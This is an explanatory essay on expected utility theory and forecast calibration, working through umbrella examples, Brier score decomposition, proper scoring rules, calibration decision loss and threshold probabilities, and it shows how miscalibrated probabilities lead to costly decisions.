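# Expected utility and calibrated predictions: what goes wrong when the probabilities behind a decision are untested

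## What goes into an expected-utility calculation, and what is a calibrated probability?

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the outcomes are uncertain. Its rule is to take the option whose possible outcomes are best on average, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Economists have also used the theory to describe and predict what people actually do, and it often fails at that, but here it is used as a normative theory, a claim about what people should do. The rule requires a measure of how good each outcome would be and a probability for each outcome, and an error in either can change the choice. Weather forecasters developed many of the methods for checking the probabilities, and much of their vocabulary is still in use.

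### The calculation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the case of someone planning a long walk who must decide whether to bring an umbrella. The walker has two acts to choose from, taking the umbrella or leaving it. Two states of the world lie outside the walker's control, rain and no rain. Each pairing of an act with a state produces an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how strongly the walker prefers it. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

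EU(A) = Σ P(o, if A) × U(o)

Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella has utility 5 whatever the weather, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

The choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. If 5, 0 and 10 are replaced with 4, 2 and 8, the walker still likes staying dry without carrying the umbrella best and getting wet least, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, never changes the choice. Utility is also not the same as money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man might sensibly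 pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to.

With the original utilities, if p is the probability of rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − p), which is more than the 5 for taking it whenever p is below 0.5. So 0.5 is the threshold probability, above which acting (here, taking the umbrella) has the higher expected utility. A walker who thinks the probability of rain is 0.3 calculates an expected utility of 7 for leaving the umbrella, and leaves it. The arithmetic is equally correct at 0.3 and 0.6, whether the probability came from a weather service, a memory of last week, or a guess.

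Expected-utility theory does not settle what a probability is. Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey took it to be a person's degree of belief, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took it to be an objective chance. It could also be the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. If it is a person's actual degree of belief, a walker with a groundless hunch about the weather can maximize expected utility as faithfully as a meteorologist can.

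### Why consistency is not enough

Defenders of the degree-of-belief reading do make one demand, that a person's probabilities fit together, and they usually defend it with the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Ramsey in the 1920s. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. Suppose, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on Bayesian epistemology, that someone believes a statement to degree 0.51 and also believes its denial to degree 0.51. If she will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 when the statement is true, and 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 when it is false, a bookmaker can sell her both. She pays $1.02 and gets back $1 either way. More generally, any betting prices that break the axioms of probability allow a Dutch book, and John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved in 1955 that prices obeying the axioms do not, at least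 for finite sets of bets. Defenders conclude that degrees of belief ought to obey the axioms, or in Bruno de Finetti's word, be coherent. Critics reply that she can refuse to bet, and that the same mismatch would let someone offer her bets that guarantee her a gain, which Alan Hájek calls the "Czech Book" argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* accordingly settles for the narrower result that if she uses incoherent beliefs to value bets, she will rate each of several bets as fair although together they are certain to lose, which is a defect in her valuations even if she never bets.

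A person's probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another. Probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain are coherent, and so are 0.01 and 0.99. A walker who gives rain a probability of 0.01 every day leaves the umbrella at home, and if it rains on 60 of the next 100 days, gets wet on all 60. Because the walker's probabilities are coherent, no bookmaker could have devised a set of bets that the walker was certain to lose money on, but one who knew the local climate could still have made good money betting against the walker. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares beliefs to maps. He writes that accurate maps of the same territory must agree with one another, but "not all consistent maps are accurate."

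### Calibration and resolution

Accuracy is harder to define, because one dry day is consistent with both a 60% forecast of rain and a 90% one. Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, explains the difference by looking at groups of forecasts. People expect about 60 of 100 events forecast at 0.6 to occur, and about 90 of 100 events forecast at 0.9. Calibration is this kind of agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Meteorologists often call it reliability, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, adds that the match need only hold up to statistical fluctuation. Höltgen is interested in calibration because it lets a person foresee how well a policy of maximizing expected utility will turn out.

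Suppose a forecaster gives 50 events a 90% chance and another 50 a 10% chance. If 35 of the first group (70%) and 15 of the second (30%) happen, her probabilities were too extreme at both ends.

Whether a forecaster is calibrated depends on which groups of events one checks. Under Höltgen's broad definition, the probabilities for a given set of events should add up to the number of events that occur. This forecaster meets that definition over all 100 events, since her probabilities sum to 45 + 5 = 50 and exactly 50 events happened, but only because her two errors cancel. Separating the 90% forecasts from the 10% forecasts reveals the miscalibration, with 45 events expected and 35 observed among the first 50, and 5 expected and 15 observed among the rest. Calibration in the ordinary sense means calibration within each group of equal forecasts, which is what matters to a person who acts whenever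 a forecast passes some threshold.

Calibration is easy to achieve if nothing else is required, as Bröcker notes. Half of the 100 events happened, so a second forecaster who said 50% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. His forecasts would have no resolution, which is the degree to which a forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. The overconfident forecaster's probabilities have some resolution, because 70% of the events in her 90% group happened, compared with 30% in her 10% group, although she overestimated the difference.

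### Scoring the forecaster

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a single number for judging such a record in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The Brier score, in the form now usual for yes-or-no events, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

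For the overconfident forecaster, each of the 35 events that happened after she said 90% adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to her total, and each of the 15 that didn't happen adds (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81, for a sum of 0.35 + 12.15 = 12.5. The 10% group is a mirror image and adds another 12.5. Her total of 25 over 100 events gives a Brier score of 0.25. The man who always said 50% gets (0.5)² = 0.25 on every event, so his score is also 0.25, even though she knows something about these events and he knows nothing.

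A decomposition that Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, introduced does tell them apart. Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base uncertainty

The miscalibration term is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group of equal forecasts, weighted by group size. The overconfident forecaster was off by 0.2 in both groups, so her miscalibration is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04. Resolution is the same weighted average, but of the squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, or base rate. Her groups had observed frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3 against a base rate of 0.5, so her resolution is also 0.04. Base uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and depends only on the events, not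 on the forecaster. Her score is therefore 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.25, because her overconfidence cancelled the benefit of telling the events apart.

If she had said 70% and 30% instead and sorted the events the same way, the squared errors in each group would add up to 35 × 0.09 + 15 × 0.49 = 10.5, and her score would be 0.21.

| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
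|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the terms can be calculated directly from such a comparison. Miscalibration is the score of the original forecasts minus the score of the recalibrated ones (0.25 − 0.21). Resolution is the score of a constant base-rate forecast minus the score of the recalibrated ones (also 0.25 − 0.21 here). Recalibrating means replacing every "90%" with "70%" and every "10%" with "30%", which requires no new knowledge of the events. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert write that statistical correction can in principle always enforce reliability (calibration) but cannot improve resolution.

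The 0.21 relies on hindsight, because whoever chose 70% and 30% already knew how the events had turned out. The same correction will help with her next 100 forecasts only if she stays overconfident in the same way, and 50 events per group is not many from which to judge that. The method also fails when nearly every forecast is a different number, because a group with one event has an observed frequency of either 0 or 1.

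The resolution term also depends on the baseline the forecasts are compared with. Siegert scored 27 years of forecasts of average European summer temperature, in kelvins, using a relative of the Brier score designed for quantities. Recalibrating the forecasts barely improved the score (0.138 to 0.136), so they were already close to calibrated. Their resolution was 0.079 when measured against the long-run spread of summer temperatures, but only 0.043 against a simple forecast based on the previous summer, which picks up some of the warming trend.

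### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score is also useful because a forecaster cannot expect to improve it by reporting a probability she doesn't believe. Suppose she thinks an event has a 70% chance and reports r. Her expected score is 0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r², which rearranges to (r − 0.7)² + 0.21. This is lowest, at 0.21, when she reports 0.7. It rises to 0.25 if she reports 0.9 and to 0.30 if she reports certainty. If the penalty were instead the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, she would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so a forecaster trying to score well would exaggerate.

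A scoring rule is proper if reporting the probability one actually believes gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to Robert Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea to at least I. J. Good in 1952. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), such rules became a principled way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s. People often convert a score into a "skill score", which measures how much of the possible improvement over a reference forecast the forecaster achieved. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

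All proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities, but they penalize errors differently. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model to forecast news events, rewarding each copy with a different strictly proper rule, and tested them on 965 further questions. The copy trained on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily, was the best calibrated. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, but its lead was small (0.1648 against 0.1653) and may be noise, since there was only one training run per rule.

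Comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions can also be misleading. The model's score of 0.165 is much better than the corrected 70%-and-30% forecaster's 0.21, but each beat a constant forecast by about 0.04. For the corrected forecaster, the constant forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25. For the model, it was 28.5%, the share of events in the test that happened, which scores about 0.204.

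### What "untested" means

Each of these measures requires a record of the probabilities a source has stated and the outcome in each case. Höltgen argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which represents a situation in some way and turns that representation into a number. A rain forecast, for example, comes from feeding measurements into a computer model. A person's hunch also comes from a method, though nobody has written it down.

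An estimate is untested if nobody has compared its source's probabilities with outcomes on this kind of question or a similar one. A long record of forecasting rain doesn't show how well a source forecasts wars. Expressing a gut feeling as a number doesn't supply a record either. Yudkowsky writes that, in general, "Numbers should come from numbers." He warns against supposing that if people translate a gut feeling into "one in a thousand", the events they say it about will happen about one time in a thousand, though he grants that translating feelings into numbers can expose inconsistencies in what a person believes.

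An untested probability can still be correct. If a newcomer with no record had said 70% for each event that the overconfident forecaster put at 90%, the newcomer would have been right and the forecaster wrong. But anyone who had kept the forecaster's scores would have known to read her 90% as 70%, while nobody would have had a record by which to judge the newcomer's 70%.

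## Why does maximising expected utility depend on calibrated predictions?

A walker who leaves the umbrella at home because that option has an expected utility of 7 will come home either dry, with a utility of 10, or wet, with 0. Checking whether following expected utility leaves the walker better off requires adding up the utilities received over many such choices and comparing the total with the sum of the expected utilities. Höltgen proved in 2024 that the two sums are equal if the predictions are calibrated on the right groups of cases, and he restates the proof in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026). Without calibration, the option with the higher expected utility can easily be the worse choice.

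### From probabilities to totals

Take a list of cases, numbered by i. In each case some event may or may not happen. Let yᵢ be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let pᵢ be the probability that a person gave it beforehand. She gets utility uᵢ(1) if the event happens and uᵢ(0) if it doesn't. Over the whole list she receives

actual total = Σ [ yᵢ × uᵢ(1) + (1 − yᵢ) × uᵢ(0) ]

Only one of the two terms survives in each case, because yᵢ is either 1 or 0. Her expected total has the same form, with her probability in place of the outcome:

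expected total = Σ [ pᵢ × uᵢ(1) + (1 − pᵢ) × uᵢ(0) ]

Höltgen's condition requires the decision maker's probabilities to be calibrated on each set of cases with equal utility. For example, across all the cases in which the event would bring her 5, her probabilities must add up to the number of those events that happen. The same must hold for every other amount, and also when she groups the cases by what she gets if the event doesn't happen.

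The proof is a matter of counting. Her actual total is each amount multiplied by the number of times she receives it. She receives 5 each time an event that would bring her 5 happens, and each time an event whose absence would bring her 5 fails to happen. Calibration makes both counts predictable. If her probabilities for 40 cases add up to 12, and 12 of the events happen, then 28 don't, and the values of 1 − pᵢ also add up to 28. In symbols, with u standing for any one of the amounts,

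actual total = Σ u × [ Σ yᵢ + Σ (1 − yᵢ) ] = Σ u × [ Σ pᵢ + Σ (1 − pᵢ) ] = expected total

The outer sum runs over the different amounts u. Inside the brackets, the sums of yᵢ and pᵢ cover the cases where uᵢ(1) = u, and the sums of 1 − yᵢ and 1 − pᵢ cover the cases where uᵢ(0) = u.

Now suppose she is comparing two policies, rules that each fix a choice in every case. If the predictions behind both policies meet the condition, each policy would deliver its expected total, so the one with the higher expected total would also deliver the higher actual total.

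This argument doesn't require the events to have true probabilities. It works in a deterministic world and for a finite list of cases. It does assume that she wants the largest total, which not everyone does.

### The umbrella, with a good forecast and a bad one

Höltgen illustrates the result with a walker who minds rain more than the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia. Getting caught in the rain without an umbrella is a loss of 3, carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 1, and the other two outcomes involve no loss. If the probability of rain is p, carrying the umbrella has an expected loss of 1 − p and going without has an expected loss of 3p. Carrying has the lower expected loss when p is above the threshold probability of 25%.

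Suppose the forecast gives a 20% chance of rain on each of 100 days. The walker leaves the umbrella at home every day, with an expected loss of 100 × 0.2 × 3 = 60 units of utility. Carrying it every day would have an expected loss of 80, one for each of the 80 expected dry days. The walker loses 60 if the forecast is calibrated and it rains on 20 days, but 120 if it rains on 40.

| Policy over 100 days | Expected cost at 20% | Cost if it rains on 20 days | Cost if it rains on 40 days |
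|---|---|---|---|
| Go without | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Carry the umbrella | 80 | 80 | 60 |

In the last column the walker loses twice the predicted amount. That is also twice as much, or 60 more, than someone would lose by carrying an umbrella every day without looking at a forecast. The walker made no arithmetic mistake and followed the rule of maximizing expected utility on all 100 days.

When the forecast is calibrated, the walker can foresee the number of wet days as well as the total. Leaving the umbrella at home means getting wet on 20 of the 100 days. Someone for whom a single soaking would be a disaster can use the same forecast to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above zero. Höltgen points out that this is the right policy for someone who wants to make the worst day as good as possible. Calibrated forecasts are just as useful to that person, so calibration alone doesn't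 establish that people should maximise expected utility. The argument also needs the premise that the total is what they care about.

### No surprises and no regrets

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two guarantees that a calibrated forecaster gives to people who act on her forecasts. The first, "no surprises", is that their average loss equals the loss they would have expected if the forecasts had been the true probabilities. The second, "no regrets", is that no other rule for turning forecasts into actions would have lost less than trusting each forecast and taking the best action for it.

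Calibrated predictions make expected-utility calculations correct on average. If it rains on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, then the average utility of going without an umbrella on those days equals the calculated expected utility, and the same is true of carrying one. The action with the highest calculated expected utility therefore has the highest average utility on those days. This holds whatever the user's utilities are, so a weather service can publish the same forecast for farmers, cyclists and wedding planners without knowing how likely rain must be before each of them changes plans.

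A person can be surprised by what a decision costs without having reason to regret it. If it had rained on 24 of the 100 days, the walker would have paid 72 instead of the expected 60, but carrying the umbrella would have cost 76, so going without was still correct. Regret without surprise is also possible, and it is harder to notice because the total cost matches the prediction. If the forecast is 10% on 100 days and 20% on another 100, the walker goes without on all 200, expecting 30 rainy days and a cost of 90. Say it does rain on 30 days and the walker pays 90, but all 30 are days with the 20% forecast. Carrying the umbrella on all 100 of the 20% days would have cost 70, with nothing to pay on the others, so a lower threshold would have saved 20.

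That forecaster meets Höltgen's condition for the policy of never carrying an umbrella, because the utilities are the same on all 200 days and her probabilities add up to the number of rainy days. She fails it for the policy of carrying the umbrella on the 20% days, so the walker can't compare the two policies by their expected totals. Höltgen shows that calibration in the ordinary sense is enough to compare every possible threshold.

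A forecaster is calibrated if and only if no decision maker who relies on her forecasts could have gained by swapping one action for another whenever a given forecast appeared. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) credits this equivalence to work by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in the 1990s. So relying on a miscalibrated forecast always harms people with certain utilities, though not necessarily everyone. When the forecast is 20% and the frequency is 40%, only people whose thresholds lie between the two choose wrongly. The walker from the Stanford Encyclopedia, with a threshold of 50%, would leave the umbrella at home either way.

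Foster and Hart (2026) make the equivalence exact in *Proper Calibeating*. They replace the squared error in the Brier score with the decision maker's own losses, and show that the new score's miscalibration term equals the decision maker's average regret. For the 100 days with 40 rainy ones, the miscalibration term in the ordinary Brier score is (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04. Measured by the walker's losses, the term is the difference between the average loss from acting on 20% and the average loss from acting on the correct 40%. The walker lost 1.2 a day by acting on 20%, and would have lost 0.6 a day by acting on 40%. The difference of 0.6 a day adds up to the 60 that the walker lost over the whole period.

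### Calibration decision loss

The usual measure of miscalibration in computer science is the expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. It is 0.2 for the walker's bad forecast. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, argue that it is the wrong measure when forecasts are meant to help people choose. In their example, a forecaster says 40% on half the days and 60% on the other half, but it rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. Her expected calibration error is also 0.2. But a person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% makes the same choices with her forecasts as with corrected ones, so the miscalibration does no harm.

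The same forecasts do harm Höltgen's walker, who carries an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above 25%. On days with a 40% forecast, the walker carries the umbrella and has an average loss of 0.8. It rains on only 20% of those days, so leaving the umbrella at home would reduce the average loss to 0.6.

To get a measure that doesn't depend on whose threshold it is, Hu and Wu look for the decision maker who suffers the most. For any one decision problem, they calculate how much the average payoff would rise if each forecast were replaced by the observed frequency for that forecast. The calibration decision loss is the largest such gain over all decision problems whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The restriction on payoffs only sets the scale, because without it one could make the loss as large as one liked by multiplying the stakes. The calibration decision loss (CDL) and the expected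 calibration error (ECE) bound each other:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

The upper bound holds because, when payoffs range from 0 to 1, a forecast that is off by 0.2 can misstate the average payoff of any action by at most 0.2. At worst, it overstates the payoff of the chosen action by 0.2 and understates that of the best one by 0.2, so the person loses at most 0.4. The walker with the bad forecast lost 0.6 a day on a scale from −3 to 0. Dividing by 3 gives 0.2, which is half the maximum loss for an error of that size.

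The lower bound matters when errors are spread over many forecasts. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who uses many probability values equally often and is slightly off on each. With 10,000 forecasts spread over 100 values, each wrong by 0.1, the expected calibration error is 0.1. For a person with a threshold of 50%, who gets 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, these errors can change the choice only when the forecast is within 0.1 of the threshold. That is about a fifth of the forecasts, so the average loss is at most 0.02.

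Gopalan and colleagues show that nobody can reliably estimate the calibration decision loss from a finite record if the forecasts can take any value. The loss allows a separate correction for every distinct forecast, so estimating it fails, as ordinary recalibration does, when few forecasts repeat. They instead propose a measure that can be estimated because it counts only the gains from simpler corrections, such as those that never reverse the order of two forecasts. Someone who uses this measure learns how much those corrections would help, but not whether a more complicated one would help further.

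### A forecaster can be calibrated and of little use

Suppose it rains on 20% of one set of 100 days and 60% of another, so the base rate is 40%. A forecaster who says 40% every day is perfectly calibrated. Höltgen's walker then carries the umbrella every day and loses 120, one for each dry day. If a forecaster can tell the two kinds of day apart and says 20% and 60%, the walker leaves the umbrella at home on the first kind, losing 60, and carries it on the second, losing 40, for a total of 100. Both forecasters give the walker no surprises and no regrets, because those guarantees concern how well people use the information in a forecast, not how much information it contains.

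Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, note that people who act on calibrated forecasts never do worse than they would have done by acting on the base rate. But it takes very little knowledge to do that well. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become nearly calibrated over time, whatever the weather does, by choosing her forecasts partly at random and adjusting to her own record. Höltgen observes that methods of this kind often end up forecasting the base rate.

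Forecasts can be useful without being calibrated. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) discusses an early-warning system in Wisconsin's public schools that estimates each student's chance of graduating on time and sorts students into high, medium and low risk of dropping out. The estimates are miscalibrated, even on average within each category, but students in the high-risk category do graduate at a lower rate than the others. A school that can help only a fixed number of students could sensibly start with that category. It would need correct percentages to work out whether the help was worth its cost.

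The same thing can happen in the umbrella example. If the better forecaster exaggerated by saying 10% and 90% instead of 20% and 60%, the walker would make the same choices and still pay 100, although they would expect to pay only 40. That is still less than the 120 that someone following the calibrated base-rate forecaster would pay.

In 2025 Juan Perdomo and Benjamin Recht went further and argued that calibration is valuable mainly for communication, because it gives people a shared way to read forecasts, and that otherwise it "doesn't mean much." Höltgen replies that a calibrated forecaster leads to better decisions than a miscalibrated one who is equally good at telling cases apart. That is correct if "better" includes ties, such as the one between the exaggerating forecaster and her accurate twin. Examples like the Wisconsin one don't refute him, because they compare forecasts that differ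 in resolution. He adds that only calibration lets people know in advance what a policy will bring them, which they need to know to choose between policies. This seems to be the stronger reply, because someone who had budgeted for a cost of 40 would be in trouble at 100, even if every choice had been right.

### How much calibration the argument needs

Höltgen's condition looks easy to meet in the umbrella example, because the walker's utilities are the same every day, the only policies in question are thresholds, and weather forecasters routinely come close to calibration at each forecast value. If the walker's utilities also depend on the wind, because umbrellas work badly in a gale, the forecasts have to be calibrated separately on windy days and on calm days. If the utilities depend on the day of the week as well, the forecasts have to be calibrated on more sets of days, each with fewer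 days in it.

In the extreme case, the walker compares every possible sequence of choices. For 10 days there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, and the best is to carry the umbrella on exactly the rainy days. The expected totals can be right for all 1,024 only if the forecast is 100% on every rainy day and 0% on every dry one. Höltgen calls exact calibration on all sets of equal utility an "extremely strong" assumption, and he proves versions of the result with weaker assumptions. If calibration is only approximate, the predicted total is approximately right. People can also group cases whose utilities are close but not equal. If the utilities in each group differ by no more than 0.1, the predicted total over 100 cases is off by at most 10.

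The condition also covers cases that haven't happened yet, while a record only covers ones that have. Höltgen connects the two with a result about sampling. If a method's predictions are too high by 0.2 on average over a large population of cases, then at most about 10% of the possible samples of 200 cases, and at most about 0.4% of the samples of 500, would show an average error below 0.05. Most large samples therefore reveal a badly calibrated method. The inference from old cases to new ones fails if they come from different populations.

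### Choices that come only once

Many important choices don't belong to any obvious series. Höltgen discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, a figure that presumably came from data on women with the same genetic mutation. If the data are good, the figure is calibrated across such women, and a doctor who advises hundreds of them can rely on it as the walker relies on a weather service, but each woman makes the decision only once. Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to hope for in a few choices with very high stakes, and suggests that it may then be reasonable to be more averse to risk than expected utility recommends.

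Defenders of expected utility also have an argument that doesn't involve a series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the case for the theory into long-run arguments and representation theorems, and Savage proved the best-known representation theorem in 1954. He started from a person's preferences among acts and set out axioms that they should satisfy if she is rational. She should be able to rank any two acts, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she should prefer A to C. Her preferences should also obey his sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome in some state of the world, what that outcome is should not affect which act she prefers. Someone choosing between two train tickets that differ only in what happens if the train is cancelled can ignore the case in which it runs.

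Savage added a few technical axioms and showed that such a person ranks acts exactly as if she had a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, and always preferred the act with the higher expected utility. Her preferences determine the probabilities uniquely. If she would rather win a prize if it rains tomorrow than win the same prize if a coin lands heads, then her probability for rain is higher than for heads. She doesn't have to calculate anything. As the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* puts it, rational people "merely act as if" they maximize expected utility.

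John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had earlier proved a similar theorem that takes the probabilities as given. The online essay *Why you must maximize expected utility* defends their version by arguing that the axioms describe what it takes to have "a consistent direction" in trying to influence the future. Neither theorem's axioms require a decision to be repeated, so they apply to a one-time decision about surgery as much as to a daily one about umbrellas.

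Critics reject some of the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility lists four sources of trouble: infinite value, goods that people can't compare, probabilities that aren't precise numbers, and aversion to risk. But even accepting every axiom doesn't ensure good results, because the axioms require only consistency. The walker who gives rain a 1% chance every day, and keeps getting wet, can satisfy all of them. An option's higher expected utility isn't evidence that it will turn out better, either. Savage's theorem derives the probabilities and utilities from the person's preferences, so saying that an option has the higher expected utility is another way of saying that the person prefers it.

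The two kinds of justification can also lead to different choices, as a commenter points out under the essay *On expected utility, part 1: Skyscrapers and madmen*. Bernoulli's pauper is sensible to take a sure 9,000 ducats over an even chance at 20,000, and Savage's axioms allow this because his utility can rise more slowly than his wealth. If he faced the same choice 1,000 times, with independent results, and cared only about his final wealth, he should gamble every time. He would win about 10 million ducats instead of a certain 9 million, with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending up with under 9 million. So the long-run argument favors the option with the highest average payout, while the axioms permit any consistent attitude toward money.

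Repeating a gamble doesn't remove the need for correct probabilities either. If the pauper believes he has an even chance but actually wins 40% of the time, 1,000 gambles will bring him about 8 million ducats. He might have come out ahead on a single gamble, but over 1,000 he is almost certain to end up with less than the 9 million he turned down.

One answer to the problem of single choices is to treat them as part of a longer series. A person who decides about surgery once also decides about jobs, houses, journeys and insurance. Höltgen shows that if several methods are each calibrated on their own cases, their predictions remain calibrated when pooled, so a lifetime of dissimilar choices can form one series. The nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce went further and held that people who reason from probabilities have to make their interests "embrace the whole community."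 Pooling works well when the stakes of the choices are similar, but it doesn't help with a choice whose stakes are far larger than all the others, because that choice is the only member of its set of equal utility. The only forecasts that can be calibrated on a single event are 0% and 100%.

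## How much does a wrong probability cost?

As in the umbrella example, a wrong probability leads to a worse choice only for people whose thresholds lie between it and the true frequency. How much each of them loses depends on the stakes and on how far the true frequency is from their threshold.

### The threshold probability

Suppose an action gains G if a prediction comes true and does harm H if it doesn't, while doing nothing has a value of 0 either way. If p is the probability that the prediction comes true, the expected utility of acting is

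EU(act) = p × G − (1 − p) × H

This is positive whenever p is above the threshold probability t:

t = H / (G + H)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the possible gain G to the possible loss H. It is 50% for an action that would gain 1 or lose 1, 80% for one that would gain 1 or lose 4, and 99% for one that would gain 1 or lose 99.

G and H are differences between acting and not acting, so the formula still works when doing nothing has consequences. In an example from Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017), Alice loses 1 if she takes her umbrella and it rains, and 2 if she takes it and it stays dry. Without the umbrella, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Taking it therefore leaves her 3 better off if it rains and 2 worse off if it doesn't, so her threshold is a 2/5 probability of rain. The formula assumes that her choice doesn't affect whether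 it rains. Someone deciding whether to bribe the boss for a promotion can't make that assumption, because the bribe may affect the outcome.

Meteorologists and doctors both use this reasoning. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) adopts a cost model from a 1922 article by Anders Ångström on weather warnings. In medicine, the usual reference is a 1975 article by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Doctors often use the formula in reverse, to find out how a patient weighs the two possible mistakes. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Another patient may reasonably weigh them differently and have a different threshold.

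### The cost of one error

Let q be the frequency with which predictions of a certain kind actually come true. The average value of acting on them is

q × G − (1 − q) × H = (G + H) × (q − t)

If a person's estimate is on the same side of the threshold as q, she makes the right choice and loses nothing from the error. If it is on the other side, she loses (G + H) times the distance from q to the threshold. This is the average loss she takes by acting or the average gain she misses by not acting. The size of this loss doesn't depend on her estimate. If her threshold is 80% and the predictions come true 70% of the time, she loses the same amount whether she believed 81% or 99%.

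Suppose a drastic option has G = 1 and H = 4, so the threshold is 80%, and the person deciding relies on the overconfident forecaster, whose 90% events happen 70% of the time. At 90%, the expected utility is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5 per event, but the actual average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. Over the 50 events that she put at 90%, the person expects to gain 25 but loses 25, because the 35 successes add 35 and the 15 failures subtract 60.

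The same forecasts do no damage to someone with a lower threshold, as the table shows for four options with the same total stakes, G + H = 5.

| G | H | Threshold | Predicted value of acting (90%) | Actual value of acting (70%) | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 60% | +1.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 88% | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 4.75 | 95% | −0.25 | −1.25 | 0 |

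In the last row the error does no harm because even the exaggerated forecast is below the threshold, so nobody acts. In every row, the 20-point overestimate makes acting look better by exactly 1, which is 0.2 × (G + H). An overestimate can therefore make a bad action look good only if the action's predicted value is smaller than the error times the total stakes, G + H. In the second row the predicted value is 0.5, so any overestimate of more than 10 points is enough. The most harmful errors push an estimate just past the threshold when the true probability is far below it, so the action looks barely worth taking.

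### Averaging the cost over all thresholds

A published forecast may reach thousands of people whose thresholds the forecaster doesn't know. Suppose that everyone's total stakes are G + H = 1 and that their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecast is 90% and the truth is 70%, the people who choose wrongly are the fifth of the population with thresholds between the two. A person in this group loses t − 0.7, which ranges from 0 to 0.2 and averages 0.1. Averaged over the whole population, the loss is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. In general it is

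average loss = (p − q)² / 2

The average loss from a wrong probability is half its squared error. The overconfident forecaster is off by 0.2 in both of her groups, which gives the miscalibration term of 0.04 in her Brier score, so the people who rely on her lose an average of 0.02 per event because of her miscalibration.

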